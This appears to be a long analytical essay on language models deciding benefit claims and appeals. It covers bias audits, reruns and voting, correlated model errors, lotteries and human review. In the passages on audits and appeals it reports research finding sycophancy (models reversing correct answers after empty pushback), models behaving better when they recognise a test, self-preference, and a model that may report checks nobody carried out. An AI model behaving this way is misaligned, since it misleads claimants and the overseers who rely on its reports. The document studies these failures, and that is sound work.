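Whether models act on such clues is less certain. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,100 anonymized résumés written for Singapore and found that the models favored those with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. But in Chen and Xiao's Australian test, the clues changed candidates' scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Still, if changing the name doesn't change the result, that shows only that the name didn't matter.

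Changing more of the file can make its documents inconsistent. Suppose the agency changes "resigned" to "dismissed" in the employer's letter, but the caseworker's note still mentions the woman's resignation. The model might then refuse her because the file contradicts itself, and the agency would wrongly conclude that the resignation had made no difference. If the agency edits every document to match, it has changed much more than one fact.

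Chatzi and colleagues faced a similar choice when they had a model invent census records and then changed people's sex. In one test, they kept every other detail that came before the person's income. In another, they let the model rewrite the details in between, such as occupation. The tests measure different things, so an agency would have to say which one it had run. In both, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female. The original records did not show this pattern, because the median incomes of men and women were identical.

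Edits also change the wording, which can alter a decision even when the facts stay the same, as Priest found with restyled consumer complaints. The wording of the deployer's own text can have the same effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the language of job advertisements for six models. Assertive, stereotypically masculine wording lowered the scores of female candidates, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means no overlap. Wording that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates by much more, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76.

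But it's easy to attribute an effect to wording when something else caused it. When Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) rephrased their instructions in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, they saw an apparent racial effect of 0.32 points. It shrank to 0.01 once they accounted for the Black and White names having appeared on different applications.

A placebo test helps with several of these problems. The agency could change a detail that plainly shouldn't matter, such as a hobby, and run that version as many times as the others. If removing a hobby changes the denial rate as much as removing the caseworker's note, the effect probably isn't specific to the note.

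A model may also behave better than usual when it detects a test. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the appeals were identical except for the names, the typical model split the money equally every time, and the average gap between White claimants and others was $36. When their stories also differed, which made the comparison less obvious, the gap rose to $121.

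Lukk thinks the models may have recognized the obvious version as a test, or may have learned from similar tests in training. They may also have been right to treat identical appeals the same way. Vohra and Ravikiran's results give some support to this last explanation, because their models ranked candidates equally even when only a hobby or neighborhood differed. But the models also described those comparisons as tests of bias or fairness 89 percent of the time, so they may have ranked the candidates equally because they recognized a test. This should be less of a problem when rerunning one claimant's file, since the model sees a single ordinary file and has no other to compare it with.

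### What audits of discrimination have found

According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older job applicants. The research either side might cite is inconsistent. According to Lukk's summary, earlier audits of language models found bias in favor of women and minorities, bias against them, or both, sometimes in the same model.

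Part of the explanation is that models differ. Gao and colleagues tested 14 of them on real job advertisements. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, put candidates with White-sounding names forward 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that economists had found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and most of the newer models also favored women. Only one of the models was from 2023, so this is weak evidence of a trend over time. But it does show that an audit of one version doesn't establish how another behaves, so the woman would need tests of the version that handled her claim.

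An audit's result can also depend on whether the model rates appeals one at a time or ranks them side by side. When Lukk's models rated appeals individually, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants on a five-point scale. They also rated Asian claimants slightly higher than White claimants, but placed them 0.067 places lower when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency medicine, using five current models and 40,726 requests, and didn't find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the overall rate was 56 percent.

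Some large effects come from the audit itself. Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés without allowing a tie. In one comparison, the models selected candidates from one group at only 0.39 times the rate of the Anglo group, which looks like severe discrimination. The gap disappeared when ties were allowed, because the models had mostly been picking whichever résumé came first. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any effect of the name, and possibly more.

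The small gaps don't show that the problem has gone away. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts, whereas Karvonen and Marks found their larger hiring gaps with more realistic ones. A model that shows little or no gap on a test prompt may still show a larger one on the prompt a deployer actually uses.

Bias can also enter before the decision, while the model is reading the file. *MortarBench* (2026) asked models that process mortgage applications which bank deposits might have come from abroad. The models picked out deposits with non-English names more often than those with English names, with an average gap of 58.3 percent. A purpose-built system reduced the gap to 33.1 percent. An audit that gave the model a summary of each applicant's finances instead of the file would miss this bias.

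Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied a model that treated 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications alike whether the name was typically Black or White. The model still represented the difference internally, and when the researchers amplified that signal at sensitive points, they could reverse nearly all of its decisions in one direction. They multiplied the signal by as much as 40, so this doesn't show that the model would discriminate in ordinary use. More worryingly, another model wrote prompts that made the first one biased against Black applicants without openly asking for that. A fair result with one prompt may therefore not hold with another.

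For someone claiming benefits, Lukk's most important finding may be that the amount people received varied with the explanation for their trouble. People whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people who had brought it on themselves, for instance by quitting. Those who blamed something stigmatized, such as drinking, got $795 more if they added that they were dealing with it. These differences are several times larger than the racial gaps. The woman might learn more by changing the caseworker's description of her departure than by changing her name.

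### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote want affected people to decide, within limits, which changes to test. One of their examples is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for jobs after taking personality tests. Under their proposal, he could ask whether a better test score would have got him an interview, and then whether being of another race would have. If the employer chose the explanation, it might tell him only that he would have been hired with a PhD, which could be true but wouldn't help him contest the rejection.

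The proposal works best for discrimination, but even then a few queries may not be enough. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant who would still have been rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but not if she were a white man. Five characteristics can be switched in 31 combinations. Even if none of them mattered, 31 separate tests at the 5 percent level would produce one or two false alarms on average.

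Queries are less helpful when a model is usually accurate but wrong about an unusual person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, presumably because vegan diets can be low in iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. A query could reveal that the prediction depends on his diet, but he would need some medical knowledge to see why that is a mistake.

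If the deployer has recorded a fact wrongly, queries are a poor way to find the error. Someone whose bank has the wrong figure for her debts might use up her allowance of queries without ever asking about debt, and it would be quicker for the bank to show her its record. Once she knows about the error, a rerun is very useful because it can test whether the correct figure would have changed the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access for this purpose. The test may not need many runs. If the correction lowers the denial rate from 0.70 to 0.30, 24 runs of each version should usually be enough to show the difference.

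Huang and Grote have in mind models that always give the same answer to the same facts. With a model that samples, their proposal could badly mislead people. Suppose the woman gets ten queries, each a single run, and uses them to change ten facts that make no difference, one at a time. As with ten replays, at least one run will almost certainly approve her claim, and she will naturally think the fact she changed in that run was the reason for her refusal. If she did find the real reason, the agency could dismiss the result as luck.

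The limit should therefore apply to questions rather than runs. For each question, the agency would run both versions several hundred times and give her the two denial rates. Even a single approval would be useful to her, because either the fact mattered or the system gives different answers on the same claim, and both are good reasons for somebody to look at her file again.

Deployers can reasonably object that people could use the answers to game the system. Huang and Grote accept this, and accept that people who are already well off would probably be best at it. The risk is greater with language models, because a well-chosen sentence of remorse might change the result. But the risk also depends on the question. If the woman learns that she would have been paid if she were a man, she has nothing to exploit in her next application. An agency could freely answer questions about race, sex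 and disputed facts, and be more careful with questions about phrasing.

The main reason to limit queries is that someone could use many of them to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information about other people. Huang and Grote admit that a limit also reduces people's chances of finding what they need. For a benefits agency using a general-purpose model, the more obvious danger is that queries could reveal material in the prompt, especially if it includes passages from other people's appeals.

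Cost is harder to dismiss because most people will need skilled help. The computing is a small job, since a few hundred extra runs add little for a system that already handles thousands of claims, but they won't know which facts to test. Huang and Grote therefore want caseworkers who understand the law and the model to help them. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that if a deployer can't afford to support challenges, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision. That is persuasive for an agency deciding whether someone gets money they need for rent, but less so for a small firm sorting a thousand applications for one job. Huang and Grote leave open how much a deployer should have to spend.

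## Does an appeal bring a new judgment or another draw from the same model?

The woman whose unemployment claim a model refused may just want to appeal rather than run tests. An agency that lets a model decide claims could also let one decide appeals, at least at the first stage. Her chances would then depend on what the agency changes between the two runs.

| Appeal | What could make the outcome differ |
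|---|---|
| Same model, same file | Chance |
| Same model, with her objections added | Chance, what she points out, and the mere fact that she objected |
| A different model, same file | Another model's reading of the same papers |
| A fresh review with new evidence | The evidence, and a reviewer who decides the case anew without deferring to the first decision |

Her denial rate of 0.7 depends on the model, the prompt and the file. If all three stay the same, an appeal is another draw at the same odds. It is a new judgment only if the odds change for a reason that bears on whether she qualifies.

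### Running the same file again

Suppose the appeal consists of two more independent runs, and the agency pays her if either ends in a grant. If her denial rate is d, both runs end in a denial with probability d², so her chance of winning is 1 − d². That is 51 percent when d is 0.7, 19 percent when it is 0.9 and about 4 percent when it is 0.98.

Reruns therefore help people with borderline files but do very little for someone the model consistently misjudges. If a model classifies "we let her go" as a resignation in 98 runs out of 100, a claimant whose employer plainly dismissed her would need 35 reruns for an even chance of at least one grant.

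In larger models, most mistakes may be consistent, with the model giving the same wrong answer each time. Pinhanez and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B nearly always repeats its answers, including the wrong ones. A much smaller Llama model, tested at a temperature of 0.7, repeated the same wrong answer on 12 percent of questions and varied its answers on 39 percent. An agency would presumably choose the larger model because it is more accurate, but rerunning a case would then correct fewer of the model's mistakes.

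People who have lost once also face worse odds than the average claimant. If half of all claims have a 90 percent chance of denial on each run and the other half have a 10 percent chance, a run approves 50 percent of claims overall. But 90 percent of the denials come from the first group, so a second run approves only 18 percent of the people who appeal.

Reruns also let weak claims through. Suppose a model has denied 200 people, half of whom qualify, and each has a 0.7 chance of denial on any run. Two more runs each would get about 102 of them approved at least once, 51 who qualify and 51 who don't. If the model is reasonably accurate, people with lower denial rates will more often be eligible, so reruns do favor eligible people to some extent. But they can't separate a good claim from a bad one when the model denies both at the same rate.

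Reruns also reward persistence. Someone who doesn't qualify and has a denial rate of 0.9 has a 65 percent chance of winning if the agency allows ten reruns. The woman, if she qualifies but stops after one rerun, has a 30 percent chance. An agency could automatically give everyone the same number of reruns, which would remove the advantage of persistence but not the wrongful approvals.

### Taking a vote

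An agency might instead run the file 11 times and accept the majority result. The probability that the majority refuses is

P = Σ C(11, k) dᵏ (1 − d)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs end in refusal.

| Denial rate | At least one approval in 2 runs | At least one approval in 10 runs | Majority of 11 runs refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | over 99.9% | 8% |
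| 0.6 | 64% | 99% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 97% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.98 | 4% | 18% | over 99.9% |

If a model denies a claim in 60 percent of single runs, a majority vote of 11 runs denies it about 75 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 runs about 98 percent. Voting makes the result steadier by favoring the model's more frequent answer. A vote of 11 therefore helps an eligible claimant whose denial rate is 30 percent, by lowering her risk of denial to 8 percent, but hurts one whose denial rate is 60 percent, by lowering her chance of a grant from 40 to 25 percent.

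A vote on appeal can therefore look more careful than a single rerun while giving the person a much smaller chance of winning. The woman would win a single rerun 30 percent of the time, but a vote of 11 runs only 8 percent of the time. The vote would correct an unlucky refusal, where most runs would have gone the other way, but most runs refuse her.

### Adding her objections

In the second kind of appeal, the agency adds the refusal letter and her reply to the prompt. If she points out that a date is wrong, the model may reread the document and correct the mistake. But it may also reverse the decision just because she objected. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy, and they often measure it with objections that contain no argument.

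Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open-weight models multiple-choice questions and answered each response with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens in reply, it corrected 43 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 14 percent of its right ones. When it had only 96 tokens, the figures were 12 and 8 percent. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

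(1 − a)c − ak.

Qwen3-4B started at 66 percent accuracy and gained 5.7 points with the longer replies. A challenge improves accuracy only if the starting accuracy is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers that are corrected after a challenge and k is the share of right answers that become wrong. Here that threshold is 76 percent.

This is a problem for appeals, because a model good enough to decide claims should be right more often than that. Suppose nine in ten refusals are correct and the model responds to challenges as Qwen3-4B did. If 100 people object without giving a reason, the model will reverse about 4 of the 10 wrong refusals and about 12 of the 90 right ones, so roughly three in four reversals will be mistakes. The real figures could be quite different, since on a set of science questions Qwen3-4B corrected half of its wrong answers and changed fewer than 4 percent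 of its right ones.

Other studies found less benefit. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models abandoned 42 and 43 percent of their right answers under pressure and corrected only 12.5 and 14 percent of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) also reports that empty challenges made models give up correct answers without correcting wrong ones. Lee's results suggest that the studies disagree partly because they differed in how much the models could write before answering again.

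*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested 11 commercial models, including recent ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers replayed each conversation with and without one line of pushback, to separate its effect from ordinary variation between runs. On short moral stories, mild pushback changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often when the model's own answers had been divided than when they had all agreed. The phrasing of an appeal may therefore matter most in borderline cases, where the result already depends on luck.

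The phrasing that worked differed between models. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user was fairly confident of the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, doubt had the larger effect, at 22 points compared with 13 for confidence. Neither phrasing had an effect on Claude Opus 5. A claimant couldn't know which phrasing would work, and neither bears on whether she is eligible.

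Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could check whether a changed answer was an improvement. After most kinds of polite pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation in 70 to 91 percent of its replies, up from 15 percent without pushback, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite view, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. An appeal to Sonnet would have been something like a second look. But both models would have produced reversals, so an agency that counted only successful appeals couldn't tell the models apart.

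A scientist's reply to a reviewer is closer to a real appeal. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 review 100 conference papers, then answered the reviews with confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence. Scores rose for 81 percent of the papers and fell for none. The average rise was only about half a point out of ten, but that could be enough to change the outcome for a case near the threshold. Human reviewers may be harder to sway this way. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) associates vague defenses with unchanged scores and evidence-backed clarifications with higher ones, although it also found that bare disagreement could help.

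An agency might respond by trying to make its model resist pressure. In Lee's test, telling Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason made no measurable difference, at least with short replies. Training may work better, but *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained not to yield to empty pressure may also become worse at correcting itself when given evidence. For a claimant with proof, that would be worse than a model that yields too easily.

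### Showing the model its first decision

An appeal that includes the refusal letter shows the model its earlier decision. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), models answered a question about a city's latitude and could then change their answer, usually after advice from a fictional second model. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when it couldn't see its first answer, but only 13.1 percent of the time when it could. The difference disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model.

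The same model gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. Its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have, given the adviser's stated accuracy. So a model can give too much weight both to its own answer and to criticism of it, and there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out in a particular appeal.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect without telling the models whose decision they were looking at. Eight models graded texts of decent quality, and some prompts mentioned that an earlier attempt had received a failing score, which was a random number. When prompts included that score, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14, while two Llama models showed no clear change.

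They also used real messages from a company's compliance system, which people had labeled correctly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of an older model's mistakes when given only the message, and 11.3 percent when also given the mistaken label. When it had classified a message correctly by itself, adding a wrong label made it switch to that label 10 percent of the time. An instruction to disregard earlier results prevented the loss of accuracy on these messages but didn't help in a separate grading test.

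The simplest precaution is to decide the appeal from the file and the claimant's new material, without the letter. But her objections will usually quote the letter, so the agency would have to remove those passages or consider them in a separate step.

Earlier decisions can also affect an appeal because some systems, like Nevada's, retrieve past appeals for the model to consult. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that four of seven models shifted their decisions toward the recorded outcomes of past cases, by 39 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The study detected no such shift in the largest Claude and GPT models. If the agency's database contains refusals that its own model wrote, an old mistake could count against the woman both when she applies and when she appeals.

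The model may also rate its own prose more highly. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that eight of nine models favored résumés they had written over equivalent ones written by people, by 26 to 98 percent. The study did not test appeals, but a model that weighs its own refusal letter against a claimant's reply is making a similar comparison. If the effect carries over, a claimant might do better by having the same model write her reply.

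### Asking a different model

A different model wouldn't share the first one's tendency to favor its own answer. But its view is independent only if it makes different mistakes, and the evidence indicates that leading models often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed questions on the subject chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini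 had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people.

A benefits decision has only two outcomes, so two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. What a claimant needs to know is how often the second model is wrong when the first was. If each model is wrong about a share e of the claims and r is the correlation between their errors, that probability is

e + r(1 − e).

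Suppose the two models are each wrong about 10 percent of the refusals that people appeal. If their errors were independent, the second model would repeat 10 percent of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.2 it would repeat 28 percent, and with 0.77 it would repeat 79 percent. The forecasting figure comes from a different kind of task, so this is only an illustration. Even with a correlation of 0.77, the second model would correct about a fifth of the first model's wrongful refusals. Rerunning the first model would correct only 2 percent of the wrongful refusals in cases that it denies 98 percent of the time.

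But the second model would also reverse correct refusals. If two models are equally accurate on the same set of claims, the number of cases where only the first is wrong equals the number where only the second is. Half of the reversals would therefore be mistakes, however correlated the models' errors are. So the second model's disagreement is again a reason to reopen a file but not to reverse the refusal, unless the agency knows that the second model is more accurate.

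Adding more models doesn't solve this. At least one of 15 models correctly answered 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. Agreement between models isn't strong evidence that an answer is right, either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, although the comparison covered only 46 difficult science questions.

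Shared mistakes also matter outside appeals, for instance to someone who applies to many employers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) expected if each firm had chosen applicants independently and at random. Some of those 20 percent were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would have rejected. Gorecki and Hardt found that total exclusion was rare, but they studied different tasks, and total exclusion is much more likely when every firm rejects three-quarters of applicants.

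### A fresh review with new evidence

New evidence can change the odds for a reason relevant to the claim. If the woman's employer texted her not to come back, adding that text to the file might lower her denial rate on each run from 0.7 to 0.1, even with the same model. Such a text would also help someone with a denial rate of 0.98 if it corrected whatever the model kept misreading, which rerunning the model would not do.

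Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, studied sellers' appeals on a large online marketplace, where a second reviewer reexamines appeals that a first reviewer has rejected. They found that the second reviewer often reversed a rejection because of additional checks, such as confirming an invoice with the supplier, rather than better reasoning about the same documents. Reversed cases involved more than twice as many checks as the others. A language model that sees only the first reviewer's documents can't replace these checks with more reasoning, and may report a check that nobody carried out.

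Their system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, can therefore approve, reject, or ask for more evidence. It asks when a necessary check requires something that is missing, such as the original purchase invoice. In tests on past appeals, a plain model agreed with the human reviewer 70.8 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 87.5 percent when the model had to tie its conclusions to actual checks and could ask for more information, and to 95.8 percent when it also had structured records of how earlier disputes were resolved. Just pasting past cases into the plain model's prompt lowered agreement to 63 percent.

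After the system went live in January 2026, it agreed with the human reviewers in 132 of its first 136 cases, and it never reinstated a seller whom they had kept blocked. The study covers only a little over 260 cases, and agreement with reviewers doesn't show that the decisions were right. Still, asking a claimant for a missing document seems more useful to her than any number of reruns, because she may have the decisive text on her phone without knowing that it matters.

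### Would an open lottery be fairer?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that certain decisions should be openly random. Suppose a hundred applicants are about equally suitable for ten apartments. A consistent model will still rank them, perhaps because of some quirk of wording, and the same people will lose every time it ranks them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) warns that this could happen across a whole market. A lottery among the borderline applicants would at least give each of them a chance.

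*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) supports this with the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. On this theory, when several people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, giving each an equal chance partly satisfies every claim, whereas a fixed rule gives the losers nothing.

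The usual objection to single runs is that like cases should be treated alike, but two people who submit identical files can get different results. Defenders of lotteries can reply that both people had the same chance. That is reasonable when there aren't enough apartments for everyone, because somebody with an equally good claim has to lose. The reply is weak for unemployment benefit, because an eligible person is entitled to the benefit and not just to a chance of it. When a benefit case is close, the agency is usually unsure of the facts, so it should try to find them out.

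A consistent rule, even an arbitrary one, also has a practical advantage, because people who keep losing for the same reason may notice the pattern and get the rule changed. That is harder when results vary by chance. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a single shared system can include randomness and a variety of systems can lack it, so the case for giving people chances isn't automatically a case for using many different models.

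The woman's refusal wasn't a fair lottery, because nobody told her there was a draw or set her odds according to the strength of her claim. To run an open lottery, the agency would first have to decide who counts as borderline, publish the odds and let someone else witness the draw. It would also have to refuse requests for another draw, because otherwise the apartments would go to whoever kept asking.

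## Does review by a person solve the problem?

Deployers and lawmakers mostly respond to these difficulties by having a person check the model's output. Nevada's referees must sign each ruling the state's tool drafts, and European law gives some people a right to human intervention. Canada's immigration department told Kémy Adé that an officer had verified the AI's output, though the officer evidently missed the error about robot panels.

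The official who reviews the woman's unemployment claim needs the full file, because a summary that turns "we let her go" into a resignation will make the refusal look correct. He needs the authority to grant the claim, and a manager who treats every departure from the model's draft as a problem can take that away without changing any rule. He needs time, because clearing 60 files in an eight-hour day leaves eight minutes for each, which may be enough to read the letter but not the documents. He also needs some sign of where the model may be wrong, such as her denial rate of 0.7, or he will have to check every sentence with equal care.

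The timing of the review also matters. A reviewer who approves a refusal before the agency sends it may have only the file and the model's account of it. On appeal, the reviewer also has the applicant's objections and perhaps new evidence. Most experiments resemble review before the refusal is sent.

### How often people catch a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the official signs a mistaken refusal. In an error of omission, he overlooks a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as a page missing from her employer's letter.

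*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger experiments with a language model. In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan. Some had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. When GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation, radiologists followed it about 31 percent of the time if they saw a single diagnosis with little explanation, and 30 percent if they saw step-by-step reasoning. If they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 80 percent of the time.

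The group with step-by-step reasoning was also 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group with no help, so people with a model can do better than people alone. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped doctors notice GPT-4's mistakes, but the figures of 31 and 30 percent give little support for that. GPT-4 was also right more often in that format. Among the patients whom GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. GPT-4 was wrong about only four to seven of the 20 patients, depending on the format, so the exact percentages are based on very few cases.

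Other experiments, none of them clearly about language models, had results ranging from disastrous to quite good. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent.

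In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, pathology experts gave up a correct judgment because of wrong advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 percent. That is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it makes people look better than the mammogram figures do. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of cases and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9 percent. Both groups more often rejected advice that was right.

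Some of this spread comes from who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks like their real work, whereas many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. This suggests that a benefits referee with years of experience may be less prone to the bias. But Dratsch's radiologists were experts too, and they still showed it, perhaps because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A referee whose tool gets nine in ten rulings right, as Nevada's contract requires, will often see a long run of good drafts before a bad one.

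How much work it takes to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when correcting took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favorably. In Nevada, a referee can sign a draft they agree with but may have to rewrite the ruling if they disagree.

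### Does a well-written reason hide the mistake?

Unlike older scoring tools, language models produce arguments for their answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the effect of such arguments in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave about 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant saw eight answers from a model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. Participants saw different kinds of explanation.

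| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

An argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it, mostly when it was right but also slightly when it was wrong. Participants rated this kind of explanation helpful 83 percent of the time, more often than any other kind. Only arguments on both sides seem to have made people noticeably more suspicious of wrong answers. But each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so even the gap between 58 and 47 percent could be due to chance.

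*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that a model's explanations made people rely on its predictions more without making their decisions more accurate. When the explanations were persuasive, people took longer to decide and their times varied more. An agency therefore can't assume that officials who spend several minutes on a draft are checking it carefully.

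The best evidence that a model's explanations help people review its answers is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer got the question right 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent for people who also saw its explanation. People who saw the explanation also agreed with the model's right answers more often, 89.2 percent of the time compared with 62.5 percent.

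The two results are compatible if the effect depends on whether the reader can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader may be able to spot a bad argument, whereas Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants couldn't check. *Trusting the Tool* likewise summarizes earlier research as showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reader who has the letter at hand can easily check the sentence "the employer's letter of March 3 states that she resigned", but would find it harder to check "on balance, the evidence suggests a voluntary departure". Links to the evidence can help, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in earlier studies looked at it.

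Review can also make a good system worse, as bare objections can, because a model that is usually right has more right answers to overturn. The LSAT model was right 60 percent of the time. People who saw its explanations kept 89.2 percent of its right answers and corrected 47.5 percent of its wrong ones, so they were right about 73 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475). At the same rates, review would lower a model's accuracy from 90 percent to 85 percent. Reviewers would presumably trust a better model more, so they would overturn fewer of its right answers but probably miss more of its mistakes. An agency can avoid part of this problem by having people review only refusals, so that they can't overturn a correct grant. Even so, at the LSAT rate, fewer than half of the people whom the model wrongly refused would get their money.

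### When a safeguard becomes an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human review can do harm. Green examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and finds three approaches: restricting decisions made "solely" by a machine, requiring that officials keep their discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can avoid the first kind of rule by adding a token human signature. The other two rely on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and Green finds that most research contradicts this assumption.

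London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores supported release, and some have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Frequent disagreement with the machine therefore does not prove that the review is good, although European and British guidance treats it as a sign that a person is really deciding.

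Green also concludes that if everyone believes a person will catch the mistakes, it becomes easier to adopt a tool that makes too many of them. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when people objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion". The blame for a bad result then tends to fall on the official who signed, who usually didn't choose the system and doesn't have the power to fix it. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs say an automated claims tool (not identified as a language model) makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Noticing these mistakes doesn't give the employees control over the tool.

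Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that its form of review works, and win public approval before it starts. Nevada, for example, could test its review by slipping drafts with known mistakes into its referees' work and counting how many they catch. Green doesn't want to leave the algorithms to decide alone.

Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where the official can't look up the right answer. Many benefits decisions depend on something that has already happened. The person who hears the woman's appeal has to decide only whether her employer dismissed her, and he can phone the employer to check. He doesn't have to judge how reliable the model is. Green's doubts about human review after a decision seem too general for that kind of case, though they are much more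 convincing when the reviewer only signs a draft.

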